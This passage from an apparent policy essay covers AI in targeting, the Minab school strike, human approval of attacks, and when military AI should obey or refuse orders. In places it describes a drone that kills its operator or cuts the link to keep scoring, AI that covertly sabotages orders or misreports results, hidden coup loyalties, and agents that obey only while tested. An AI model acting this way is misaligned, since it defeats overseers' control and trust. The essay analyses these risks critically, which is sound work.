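3. Soldiers sometimes choose not to.
4. A weapon that follows only the letter of the law will attack every lawful target it finds.
5. Replacing soldiers with such weapons therefore removes a source of mercy that the law leaves room for, and could turn a selective use of force into the maximum that the law allows.
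6. So a human should be able to intervene in each attack, even if this doesn't improve compliance with the law.

Walzer discusses an example from the Spanish Civil War, in which George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him. He wrote that he held back partly because he was a poor shot and partly because a man in that state is "visibly a fellow-creature".

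Losing this restraint could lead to more deaths even if the machines are careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers attack 60 of every 100 lawful targets they come across and kill an average of two civilians per attack, or 120 in total. Machines that attack all 100 and kill an average of 1.5 civilians per attack would kill 150. They would also kill the enemy soldiers at the 40 targets that the human soldiers did not attack.

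It is uncertain how much restraint soldiers show. Stories like Orwell's come from people close enough to see their enemy, and artillery crews rarely are. The survey of American troops in Iraq suggests that soldiers also use their discretion to do harm. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that emotions such as anger can make soldiers crueller, so they base their case on choice itself rather than compassion. They think it matters that the attacker could spare the target, even on a whim, and that the target can hope for this. But the value of Orwell's decision seems to lie in his reason for it rather than in his freedom to choose. A weapon that spared one target in ten at random would also give people something to hope for, yet hardly anyone would call it humane.

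If reasons matter more than freedom, perhaps engineers can program the restraint. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that this would weaken their argument, though they object that the mercy would still be scripted. They also accept that using machines might be justified anyway if it dramatically reduced suffering. Some programmed restraint is clearly possible, since armies already set themselves limits that go beyond the law, and a designer could add a rule against firing at soldiers who are bathing or asleep. Probably no designer would have thought of the trousers, but a model trained on a lot of human writing might recognise such a case without a specific rule.

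It is less clear that armies would want such a weapon. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance that would require attackers to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, for instance by capturing a fighter when they easily could, but important states rejected it. A government that won't impose this rule on its soldiers has little reason to build it into a weapon, and Shany and Shereshevsky find few signs that any state plans to.

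Having a human approve each attack doesn't guarantee restraint either. Shany and Shereshevsky draw an important moral distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. But in Iran, people approved the targets that Maven helped to prepare, and the campaign still hit 13,000 targets in its first month. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". This suggests that people who approve targets quickly may add little restraint of their own, although the list didn't contain everything the law allowed US forces to attack.

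### Why proportionality resists code

Proportionality often has no yes-or-no answer, unlike distinction, which has one even when it is hard to determine from sensor data. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war crimes tribunal adopted this standard. It acknowledged that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh civilian deaths differently, and that commanders from different armies wouldn't always agree in close cases. When two reasonable commanders disagree, the law can accept either judgement, so there is no single correct output for a program to compute.

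Civilian lives and military advantage also have no common unit, which philosophers illustrate with a test. Suppose a planner can't decide whether six civilian deaths would be excessive to destroy an enemy bunker. If the deaths and the military advantage balanced exactly, lowering the expected deaths to five would settle the question. But the planner would probably be just as unsure about five. This suggests that no common scale exists, though it may mean only that the scale is imprecise. A scoring rule with a fixed weight for each death would give an answer in either case, but that answer would depend on the weight someone chose. Armies do put numbers on civilian harm, such as casualty thresholds, but a strike below the threshold can still be disproportionate.

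The military advantage also changes with events. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage on the morning enemy tanks are due to cross it, and almost none once they have crossed. To assess this, a system would need information about both sides' plans, including some that commanders have never written down.

A developer could avoid defining proportionality by training a model to predict what experienced commanders would decide. The model would learn what commanders usually approve, which may include attacks that a reasonable commander should reject. A more limited program could flag only attacks that every reasonable commander would call excessive. It would leave close cases to people, and might catch a few excessive attacks that a tired officer would miss.

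Even a program that weighed everything correctly could misjudge an attack if its information were wrong. Just Security points out that an officer who believed the Minab school was an unoccupied military building might have expected very few civilian deaths and so judged the attack proportionate.

### Blocking only the clearest cases

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose leaving judgements of proportionality to people. In their "minimally-just" design, humans choose the target in the usual way, and the weapon's AI can only call off the attack. It does so if it unexpectedly detects something protected, such as a Red Cross symbol, a listed hospital or school, or a person surrendering. Galliott and Scholz contrast this with "maximally-just" designs, which attempt full legal judgement. The most advanced of these is Arkin's ethical governor, which evaluates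 attacks that the robot itself proposes, including whether they are proportionate.

The best reason to prefer the minimal design is that its mistakes can't start an attack. Its AI can only cancel a lawful strike or fail to stop an unlawful one that people had already ordered. A maximal system might wrongly conclude that an attack is permissible and kill somebody no human had chosen. Cancelling a strike can also lead to deaths, for example if the target was a rocket launcher about to fire at a town. But an army can add the minimal design to weapons it already has without giving them any new power to kill.

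Galliott and Scholz also argue that full legal reasoning may need more computing power than a small, expendable weapon can carry, and that operators who leave moral decisions to a machine may lose the skill to make them. The first argument has weakened since 2018 because chips and models have improved a great deal. The same improvement may have strengthened the second, because people rely more on systems that are usually right.

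An enemy could exploit the minimal design by illegally painting a red cross on an ammunition depot. Galliott and Scholz reply that the weapon reacts only to protected objects that the planners didn't expect. If the planners have already seen the cross and asked the Red Cross whether the site is genuine, they can order the attack to go ahead.

Enemies might also try to fool the AI with camouflage. In one experiment, researchers put marks resembling wear and tear on stop signs, and an image classifier misclassified every one as a 45-mile-per-hour speed sign. Another team then tested software that first locates the sign in the scene, and it identified the stop signs correctly every time. Galliott and Scholz find this encouraging, but they want armies to share code and images so researchers can keep testing such systems in realistic conditions.

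It is unclear whether a minimally-just missile would have spared the school in Minab. A painted sports field is not a protected symbol, and a list of schools based on the same military records would have contained the same mistake. A list based on public maps would have been more accurate, because open-source mapping data already showed that the site had become civilian. The safeguard is therefore much more useful if its data and the target list come from different sources.

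Neither design addresses whether the war itself is lawful. Iran's ambassador told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that the United States and Israel were waging a war of aggression. Both designs would work the same way whether or not that was true.

### Minab and the duty to verify targets

The 1977 protocol requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. If they doubt whether a place normally used by civilians, such as a school, is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it isn't. The Minab strike has become the main test case for whether an army can meet these duties at the speed AI allows.

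The basic facts are well established. Satellite images show that the school had its own public entrances and a sports field, and that the nearby watchtowers were gone. Missile fragments and video point to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. These findings reached the public through unnamed officials, but they fit the physical evidence.

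O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while a letter from lawmakers to Hegseth, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), puts it at 175. Reports also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the site. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

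Explanations of why nobody caught the error are still allegations, mostly from unnamed sources. Three people told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's computer systems didn't share information.

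Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school. In March, the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) describes a September Bloomberg report in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed overreliance on AI, old satellite images and staff cuts among the causes. Both accounts could be true, since people can rely too much on software that repeats a human mistake. But the Pentagon has not published anything that shows what, if anything, the software did with this target.

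The facts already established are enough to conclude that the attack probably broke the law. Human Rights Watch (2026) considers the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security reaches a similar conclusion, because the building was stationary and visible by satellite, and the school had had an online presence for years. The United States holds that an attacker who reasonably and in good faith believes a target is lawful has complied with the principle of distinction, but a belief that nobody checked for a decade is hard to call reasonable.

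A war crime is much harder to prove, because it generally requires intent, and negligence isn't enough. Just Security describes dereliction of duty under American military law as a more realistic charge. When an error passes from an old database through several programs to a busy officer, it will seldom be the case that anyone meant to hit a school, so violations of the law that aren't war crimes may become more common as armies automate targeting.

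Whether a thorough check is feasible depends partly on how much time there is. If 50 reviewers each work 12 hours on the first day of a war and must clear 1,000 targets, they have 36 minutes for each, and they could argue that this is too little. But the United States and Israel chose when to start the war and how many targets to hit on the first day. The school had been there for at least ten years, so staff could have checked it in any week before the attack. Lack of time is a better excuse when the target is a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. If an army could escape the duty to verify by attacking faster, civilians would have the least protection on the days with the most strikes.

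Officials treat the speed as an achievement. Testifying for the Pentagon to a House committee in May, Stanley (2026) cited faster targeting in Central Command as proof that the Pentagon's AI strategy works, and said Maven's tools "amplify human judgment". But witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026).

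Lawfare attributes the problem to a flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not AI is part of it. That is probably the right cause, but speed multiplies the effects. If analysts mislabel one target in 1,000, then 13,000 strikes would hit about 13 wrong places. Software that halved the error rate but let the army attack four times as often would double the number of mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. The Pentagon has also cut the staff who might challenge those assumptions. The lawmakers' letter cites reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team fell from more than ten people to one full-time employee.

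Better verification of targets wouldn't prevent every such death. On 1 September a bomb reportedly missed a communications complex in the Iranian town of Kuhestak and killed five people at a wedding nearby. The Pentagon hasn't acknowledged responsibility. If the reports are correct, the target may well have been lawful, and the question is whether the planners took enough care to find out who was next to it.

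AI could do much of the checking by comparing every target with recent satellite images, public maps and school websites, and listing the ones that seem to have changed. A simpler program could block any fixed target that nobody had verified in the past year. Lewis says armies rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. If CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon's software already warned that some of its intelligence was old, and officials went ahead anyway. A block that only a senior officer could lift would have been harder to ignore than a warning, though it would have slowed the first day's attacks.

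## Obedience to human command, and when a system should refuse

Suppose software blocks a strike on a building because nobody has checked it recently, and a general orders the software to proceed. It can follow its rule or obey the general. Many officers would want it to obey, because an army can't work unless people follow orders. But following orders can mean several things.

### Three forms of obedience

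Literal obedience means carrying out an order exactly as worded. Obeying the commander's intent means pursuing the order's purpose, even if the situation has changed since the commander gave it. Obeying the lawful chain of command means following the decision of whoever has legal authority over the matter, which matters when two superiors disagree.

An order's wording, its purpose and the commands of a more senior officer can require different actions. For example, at six in the morning a colonel tells a system that controls armed drones to destroy every vehicle that crosses a certain bridge after seven. The colonel wants to stop enemy tanks from reaching a town. At ten past seven, two buses full of refugees drive onto the bridge, while the tanks cross the river at a ford a kilometre away. By then the general above the colonel has agreed to a ceasefire and ordered every unit to hold its fire.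 The colonel thinks the ceasefire is a trick and hasn't withdrawn the order.

| Form of obedience | Buses on the bridge | Tanks at the ford |
|---|---|---|
| Literal order | Destroys them | Ignores them |
| Commander's intent | Lets them pass | Attacks them |
| Lawful chain of command | Lets them pass | Holds its fire |

Literal obedience works badly here because the system would kill the refugees and let the tanks through. Its one advantage is that the colonel can predict what the system will do. Western armies mostly train their officers to follow intent instead. Under what the US Army calls mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and the intended result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it when the plan fails or they lose radio contact.

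A machine that follows a commander's intent has to guess the purpose of an order, and it may guess wrong. If the colonel's real aim was to keep the bridge clear for engineers who were about to blow it up, drones that flew to the ford would have left the engineers unprotected. Language models are much better at this than older software. But the more a commander relies on their guesses, the more the models are choosing what to attack.

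A system can't follow the chain of command by rank alone. In the United States, orders run from the president through the defence secretary to the commander of the forces concerned. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, advises the president but commands no combat forces, so a system that obeyed the highest rank would obey the wrong person. Identifying the lawful chain gets much harder when a court suspends a president's order, or when a parliament removes a president who won't leave. People then disagree about who is in the chain, and a system can't obey anybody without taking a side.

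### The case for obedience

If a colonel orders a massacre, a court can try the colonel. If a system departs from its orders and kills people, the colonel can truthfully say that nobody ordered the killings, and the developer can say it never chose a target. Refusals create the same gap in accountability. When a system declines to fire at a rocket launcher and the launcher's rockets then hit a town, no officer has decided to accept that risk.

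Other units also plan around what a system will do. Infantry may advance at five o'clock because the guns are due to fire at that time. They will be in great danger if the software controlling the guns delays firing while it evaluates whether the barrage is ethical.

The argument from democracy seems to me-too easily dismissed by people who expect a machine's morals to resemble their own.

Voters choose a government, and the government directs the army. An officer who dislikes a policy can argue or resign, but has no veto. If the army's software refuses any order it was trained to treat as immoral, the people who trained it have a veto that no voter gave them. Software that can refuse to bomb a city on moral grounds could also refuse to carry out a ceasefire because it judges that the enemy deserves to lose.

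Scale makes mistaken refusals worse. A soldier who misjudges an order affects one unit, while a model installed in every unit can make the same mistake across the whole army at once. Most refusals could well be mistakes, because most orders are lawful. If one order in 1,000 is manifestly unlawful, and the software refuses 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the lawful ones, then out of 100,000 orders it rightly refuses 90 and wrongly refuses 999.

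A system can also escape human control because doing so helps it achieve its objective. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force gave an example, which he later said was a thought experiment that the Air Force had never run. A drone earned points for destroying missile sites and missed out on points when its operator told it to spare one, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's messages. Scoring a drone this way would create an incentive to cut the link. If the operator vetoes three of ten sites worth 10 points each, cutting the link raises the drone's score from 70 to 100.

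### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, addresses this danger by ranking human control above finishing a task. Models would have to count any breach of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Hamilton's drone would then gain nothing by cutting the link, provided training had actually instilled the rule.

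*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that under Microsoft's code, models must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown, and must not hide records of their actions from human auditors. Autonomous work needs an agreed stopping point, after which a model may not continue or restart without fresh authorisation. A model must fail any task it can finish only by meaningfully violating the code. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the same limits apply to any other AI to which a model hands part of its work.

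A model under the code must always obey an order to stop but may decline an order to act, which differs from the obedience expected of a soldier. The code ranks first, the policies of the organisation that deploys the model second, and the wishes of individual users third, so a defence ministry would come second and its officers third. The code also forbids any help with cyberattacks, which would rule out much of what a military cyber command does. "Human control" here partly means control by Microsoft, and whether a supplier should have that power over an army is a separate dispute.

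Treating orders to stop differently from orders to act is still a good idea for most weapons, because a drone that turns back kills nobody. It works less well for defences. If an air-defence battery shuts down while missiles are on their way, hundreds of people may die, and people plotting a coup might begin by switching off the systems that guard the parliament. A duty to accept shutdown is therefore safe only if there is a reliable way to establish who may order it.

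In September, Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train its models. It planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code covers only the company's own MAI models, not others that it hosts. Hennis notes that Microsoft calls the document a north star rather than a guarantee of how its models perform today.

### The case for refusal

On 29 October 1956 an Israeli battalion commander ordered border police to shoot anyone who broke a new curfew in a group of Arab villages. Many villagers were at work in the fields and hadn't heard about it. At Kafr Qasim the police shot them as they came home, killing nearly 50. In most of the other villages, officers who had received the same order let people go home. An Israeli court later convicted several of the policemen, and its judge wrote that a "black flag" flies over such an order.

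International criminal law now has a similar rule. A soldier can't excuse a war crime by citing a manifestly unlawful order, and orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. The duty to refuse doesn't cover orders a soldier thinks are unwise or wars a soldier thinks are unjust.

Fully obedient machines would have done in every village what the police did at Kafr Qasim. If they had instead recognised the order as manifestly unlawful, they would have refused it in every village, which no human force is likely to manage. Mistaken refusals do so much harm because the machines all act alike, but this also makes correct refusals unusually effective.

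#### Coups without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, think the loss of human refusal could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They have in mind AI more capable than today's armies use, able to replace soldiers and officials. They describe three routes:

- A head of government or military leader could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone.
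- The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.
- A few insiders could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use its skill at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power.

Past cases suggest that coups depend on people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days. But one refusal often isn't enough. When General Xu Qinxian declined to lead the 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, his superiors replaced him and the army entered the city. Human refusal works when too many people refuse for a leader to replace them all. Partial refusal is unlikely in a force run by copies of one model, because if one copy complies, the rest probably will too.

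Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI developers write and enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, audit the systems for secret loyalties, and share access to the most capable ones among several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading AI projects more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

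Buying from several suppliers is probably the easiest of these to adopt, since armies already do it for other reasons. If a coup needs most of the force and each supplier has a 1 in 100 chance of hiding a secret loyalty to the plotters, relying on a single supplier gives them a 1 in 100 chance of having the force they need. With three suppliers of equal size, at least two would have to be compromised, and the chance falls to about 3 in 10,000 if the suppliers are truly independent. Using several suppliers would not stop a president who openly commands all three systems, so the systems themselves would have to refuse the president's orders.

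#### Law as the standard for refusing

Basing a system's refusals on law avoids giving its developers a moral veto. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as those it places on people, and that designers should have to build agents that comply. By an agent they mean a system that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer, a definition restated in the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. A law-following agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law for them, unlike what they call an "AI henchman", which would commit crimes for its user if that helped.

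In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose their strictest requirement for governments. They argue that before officials give agents any government power, someone should verify that the agents obey the law even when told not to. An army could test this in a simulation by having people who appear to have authority over a system give it unlawful orders.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent for giving duties to something that isn't a legal person in Spanish law, which already recognises entities without legal personality. Hernandez Delgado is more doubtful about the engineering, because an agent might follow the law while people are testing it and stop once they are no longer watching. If that happens, tests with simulated orders would prove little.

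Someone also has to decide what the law is. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that several harsh interrogation methods, including waterboarding, were not torture. The department later withdrew the advice. A system that deferred to the government's lawyers would have helped with the interrogations. If it had relied on its own reading of the law instead, it would have overruled the government, which brings back the problem of the unelected veto. As a compromise, a system could refuse only orders that no reasonable lawyer could defend. That would stop another Kafr Qasim, but perhaps not a practice that officials had defended in long memoranda. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account only a first step, and the question of whose reading of the law a system should follow seems to be one of its largest gaps.

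### Comply, ask, refuse or report

A system that receives a doubtful order can comply, refuse openly, tell the person who gave the order what looks wrong and wait for an answer, or report the order to somebody else with authority, such as a higher commander or a military lawyer. The best choice depends mostly on whether the person giving the order is mistaken, malicious or an impostor.

#### A misidentified convoy

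In February 2010 an American drone crew followed three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan and took the passengers for insurgents. Analysts watching the same video in Florida reported seeing children. The crew played this down, and the ground commander, who had to decide whether to strike, never got a clear account of the doubt. Helicopters attacked, killing as many as 23 civilians.

The commander was acting in good faith, so a system that asked him about the order could have prevented the deaths, as long as its question reached him. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike on a civilian convoy would kill 20 people, and that letting an enemy convoy escape would lead to the deaths of five soldiers. Asking takes a few minutes, which lets an enemy convoy escape one time in ten, but it prevents half of all mistaken strikes. If all lives count equally, the system should comply when the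 chance that the convoy is civilian is below about 5 per cent, ask when it is between 5 and 31 per cent, and refuse above that. If the system explained its doubts well enough to prevent nine mistaken strikes in ten, asking would remain the best choice until the chance reached about 69 per cent, so the system would have much less need to refuse.

#### A domestic crackdown

If a president who has lost an election orders the army's AI systems to surround the parliament and jam its members' phones, it is nearly useless for the systems to ask for confirmation, because the president will give it. Asking might still help a little if the question is also shown to officers who don't want to be on record as approving the order.

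Open refusal is the strongest response here, particularly if every copy of the system refuses at once. Reporting could warn the parliament or the courts in time to act, but a system that reports on its commanders is dangerous in ordinary times. It might mistake a secret but lawful operation for a coup and reveal it, and officers who fear this will keep information from the system. A legislature could reduce the risk by naming in advance who may receive such reports and ensuring that commanders know about the arrangement.

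#### Forged orders

An enemy who breaks into a network might send an order in a general's name for a battery to fire on its own side. Asking for confirmation helps only if the system uses a separate channel, because the enemy would confirm the order if the request went to them.

Microsoft's draft has a useful rule about which instructions a model must follow. Hennis explains that content from files, websites, software tools and other AI systems carries no authority by default, so a model has no duty to follow an order just because it reads one in a document. An army would add digital signatures, which let a system check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Signatures don't help if the enemy has stolen the key or if the general is signing under threat.

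A system that detects a forged order should refuse it and report it, because the forgery means that the enemy is inside the network and may be sending others. An enemy can also exploit refusal by faking a court ruling or evidence that a target is a hospital, which could make a law-following system stop fighting when the enemy chooses. The system should therefore check the source of any reason to refuse as carefully as it checks the source of an order.

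### Why refusal should be open

A system that objects to an order could also pretend to obey but deliberately do the work badly. It might aim slightly wide, leave the best option off a list or falsely report that a target has moved.

If a system disobeys an order covertly, the commander plans on false information. When drones openly refuse to attack a column of tanks, the commander can send artillery, overrule the refusal where the rules allow it, or realise that the order was wrong. If the drones instead miss on purpose without saying so, the tanks reach a town that hasn't prepared for them. The commander can't correct the system either, because a miss caused by an objection looks just like a miss caused by wind. After one such case comes to light, officers have to wonder whether each error the system makes is deliberate.

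Yet quiet reluctance has sometimes served people well. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, troops went to the National Assembly, but many moved slowly and avoided using force. Lawmakers were able to meet, and within hours they voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later attributed this partly to how passively soldiers and police had carried out their duties. If those soldiers had openly refused at the start, Yoon might have replaced them with more willing ones.

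This is the best argument for letting machines stall, and it identifies a real drawback of open refusal, which is that it warns a plotter to look for another tool. But the South Korean soldiers were many separate people, each making a limited choice under threat of punishment. A model that secretly disobeys on its own judgement could do so across an entire army, in cases far less clear than a coup. Such concealment would also make secret loyalties harder to find. An auditor who discovers that a system hides its disobedience can't easily tell whether it is protecting the constitution or waiting for a plotter's signal. Auditors have a much better chance of finding secret loyalties if any concealment counts as a fault.

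### Approving every step

Many governments and companies hope to avoid these problems by having a person approve whatever an AI system does. That protects people only if the approval gives the person real control.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for meaningful human control. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Each outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it. Having a person press a button is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet these conditions. For example, a missile-defence gun that does what its crew wants in situations they understand may be under better control than a planning system whose every proposal a tired officer approves.

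An officer chooses from the options the system shows. If software drafts 40 responses to a border incident and displays the top three, all of them air strikes, the officer can reject all three without learning that a phone call to the other side's headquarters was ranked ninth.

Small steps can also add up to something that nobody would have approved as a whole. In a crisis, an adviser might propose moving a ship, then jamming a radar, then dispersing some missiles. If each step carries a 3 per cent risk of starting a war, an official who accepts risks of up to 5 per cent will approve every one. After 20 steps the chance that a war has started is about 46 per cent, a risk the official never decided to take.

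A plotter's AI system could also divide the steps of a coup among different people. It could ask one officer to approve a change to the guard roster, another to book lorries, and a third to shut down a telephone exchange for maintenance. Each request is lawful, and so is each task the system gives to other AI agents, so even law-following agents might help without noticing the coup. Microsoft's rule that such agents must keep to the same limits doesn't solve this, because they may not know what the whole job is for.

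Real control would need somebody to see the whole plan, including its purpose and likely outcome, before approving the first step, and to have the time and authority to reject it. Approval should lapse if the plan changes, much as Microsoft's draft requires fresh authorisation once a model reaches its agreed stopping point. This would slow operations down, and an army that counts speed as a success will be tempted to keep the approval button without the full review. Either arrangement might count as the human involvement in major military operations that, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed on in November 2026.

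## Domestic security and surveillance: whose safety the system serves

Security agencies can use much the same software to watch both foreign enemies and their own citizens. At home, though, the officials who command a system may endanger the people it watches. A system that obeys those officials perfectly could then make the public less safe.

### The state, the government and the people

"National security" can mean the survival of the state's territory and institutions, the current government's hold on power, or the security of the people living in the country. The last of these, often called human security, includes safety from violence by officials.

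Suppose a threat-detection system has data on four people in a capital city. One is a foreign agent copying missile designs, and another is planning to shoot people at a market. The third is a journalist with proof that a minister took bribes, and the fourth is a police captain who beats prisoners. A system that protects the state would probably rank the agent as the top threat. One that protects the government would rank the journalist first, and one that protects the people would rank the gunman first and also flag the captain.

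This can happen even if nobody tells the system to target journalists. If developers train it on old police files, it will learn to flag the kinds of people the police used to investigate. Those files are unlikely to cover the captain, because the police who opened them were the captain's colleagues.

The interests of a state and its people often overlap. Stolen missile designs, for example, could endanger everybody. But a tool for finding foreign threats can easily be used domestically. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant, which also swept up messages from Americans in touch with them. The FBI has admitted improperly searching the data for people involved in the January 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested in the 2020 racial justice protests, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance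 watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). An official report quoted by the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, put the number of rule-breaking searches related to civil unrest in the tens of thousands between November 2020 and December 2021. These searches suggest that limits on a tool's purpose are weak once the data are in a searchable database. They don't look like an attempt to protect one party, since the rioters and the protesters were mostly on opposite political sides.

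### Three million false alarms

Suppose a country of 300 million people contains 3,000 who are planning serious violence, and a detector correctly classifies 99 per cent of them and 99 per cent of everyone else. It flags 2,970 of the real threats and misses 30, but it also flags about 3 million innocent people. A flagged person therefore has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a real threat. If each check takes ten hours, checking everyone flagged would occupy about 17,000 investigators for a year.

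For half of the flagged people to be real threats, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 innocent person in 100,000, instead of 1 in 100. A second test of the same accuracy would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, but about 30,000 innocent people would still be flagged alongside 2,940 threats. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since a journalist who often phones militants, for example, would look suspicious on both tests.

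Agencies can fairly reply that they seldom screen a whole population this way. The National Security Agency (NSA) used to collect nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies, but its analysts had to start with a number they reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. Medine (2014) told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* that they could then follow its contacts for up to three steps. Even so, if every phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, three steps would reach about a million phones, while two would reach about 10,000. Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an official watchdog, which recommended a limit of two steps.

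### What a missed threat is worth

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers the alarm. These invented figures show what one detector might do at three settings.

| Alarm threshold | Real threats caught | Real threats missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Medium | 2,400 | 600 | 300,000 |
| Low | 2,970 | 30 | 3,000,000 |

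If each false accusation counts as 1 unit of harm and each missed threat as *M* units, the total harm is *M* × threats missed + innocent people flagged. The high threshold does the least harm if *M* is below 330, the medium one if *M* is between 330 and about 4,700, and the low one if *M* is higher. Engineers can measure how often the detector errs, but choosing *M* requires a judgement about how many innocent people it is acceptable to accuse to catch one more attacker.

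By the same reasoning, the system should flag a person when the chance that they are a threat exceeds 1/(1 + *M*). If *M* is 100,000, that threshold is slightly below the average person's 1 in 100,000 chance of being a threat, so the system should flag even someone about whom it has no information.

The right threshold for an alarm depends on what the alarm leads to. A false alarm does little harm if an analyst spends ten minutes on a file and closes it, but a great deal of harm if the police arrest the person or a bank freezes their account. A threshold that makes sense for a second look is therefore much too low for an arrest, and an agency that uses one list for both purposes will have the wrong threshold for at least one of them.

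The two kinds of error also don't affect officials equally. Officials are blamed for a missed attack, whereas someone who loses a job after a secret investigation may never find out why. This gives even honest officials a reason to set *M* too high. A government that mainly wants to protect itself has a worse incentive, because a false accusation against an opposition organiser may be useful to it. If it counts such accusations as benefits, the calculation favours flagging every opponent, however good the detector is at telling the innocent from the guilty.

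### Data that governments can buy

Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, which became part of a wider dispute over who may limit military AI. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.
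2. Each of these records may be harmless by itself.
3. Powerful AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anybody's life, automatically and on a massive scale.
4. So far as this is legal, it is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI.
5. A promise to use AI only lawfully therefore doesn't rule out mass surveillance.

If an analyst needed 20 hours to assemble a profile of one person, profiling 300 million people would take more than 3 million analysts a full year. If software could do it for ten cents a person, profiling everyone would cost 30 million dollars. The high cost of profiling once protected people's privacy, so legislators had little reason to write a law that did the same.

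The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, has acknowledged that data which seem harmless individually can raise significant privacy concerns when combined and analyzed with better tools (ODNI, 2024). An earlier report for the office found that the agencies didn't know how much purchased data they held or what they were doing with it, according to *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023).

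The fourth step is less secure and open to two objections. First, the purchases may be illegal. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for electronic location tracking. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) points out that the government has never published its legal reasoning for buying similar data without a warrant, and that no independent court has ruled on the question. Second, the law may reflect a choice rather than a delay. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it left out the warrant rule that privacy advocates had long wanted for searches about Americans. That rule concerned intercepted messages rather than purchases, but its omission shows that legislators sometimes knowingly leave a gap open.

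Officials also have reasons to keep buying data. ODNI describes purchased data as often having "critical intelligence value", and notes that foreign adversaries buy it too. Lindsay Rodman, a Pentagon lawyer, said that a law requiring a warrant would create "serious obstacles", according to The Record. Adversaries' purchases are a good reason to stop companies selling the data to anybody, but a weaker reason for the government to buy it, because the government can arrest people in the United States and a foreign spy agency can't.

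### The wording of OpenAI's contract

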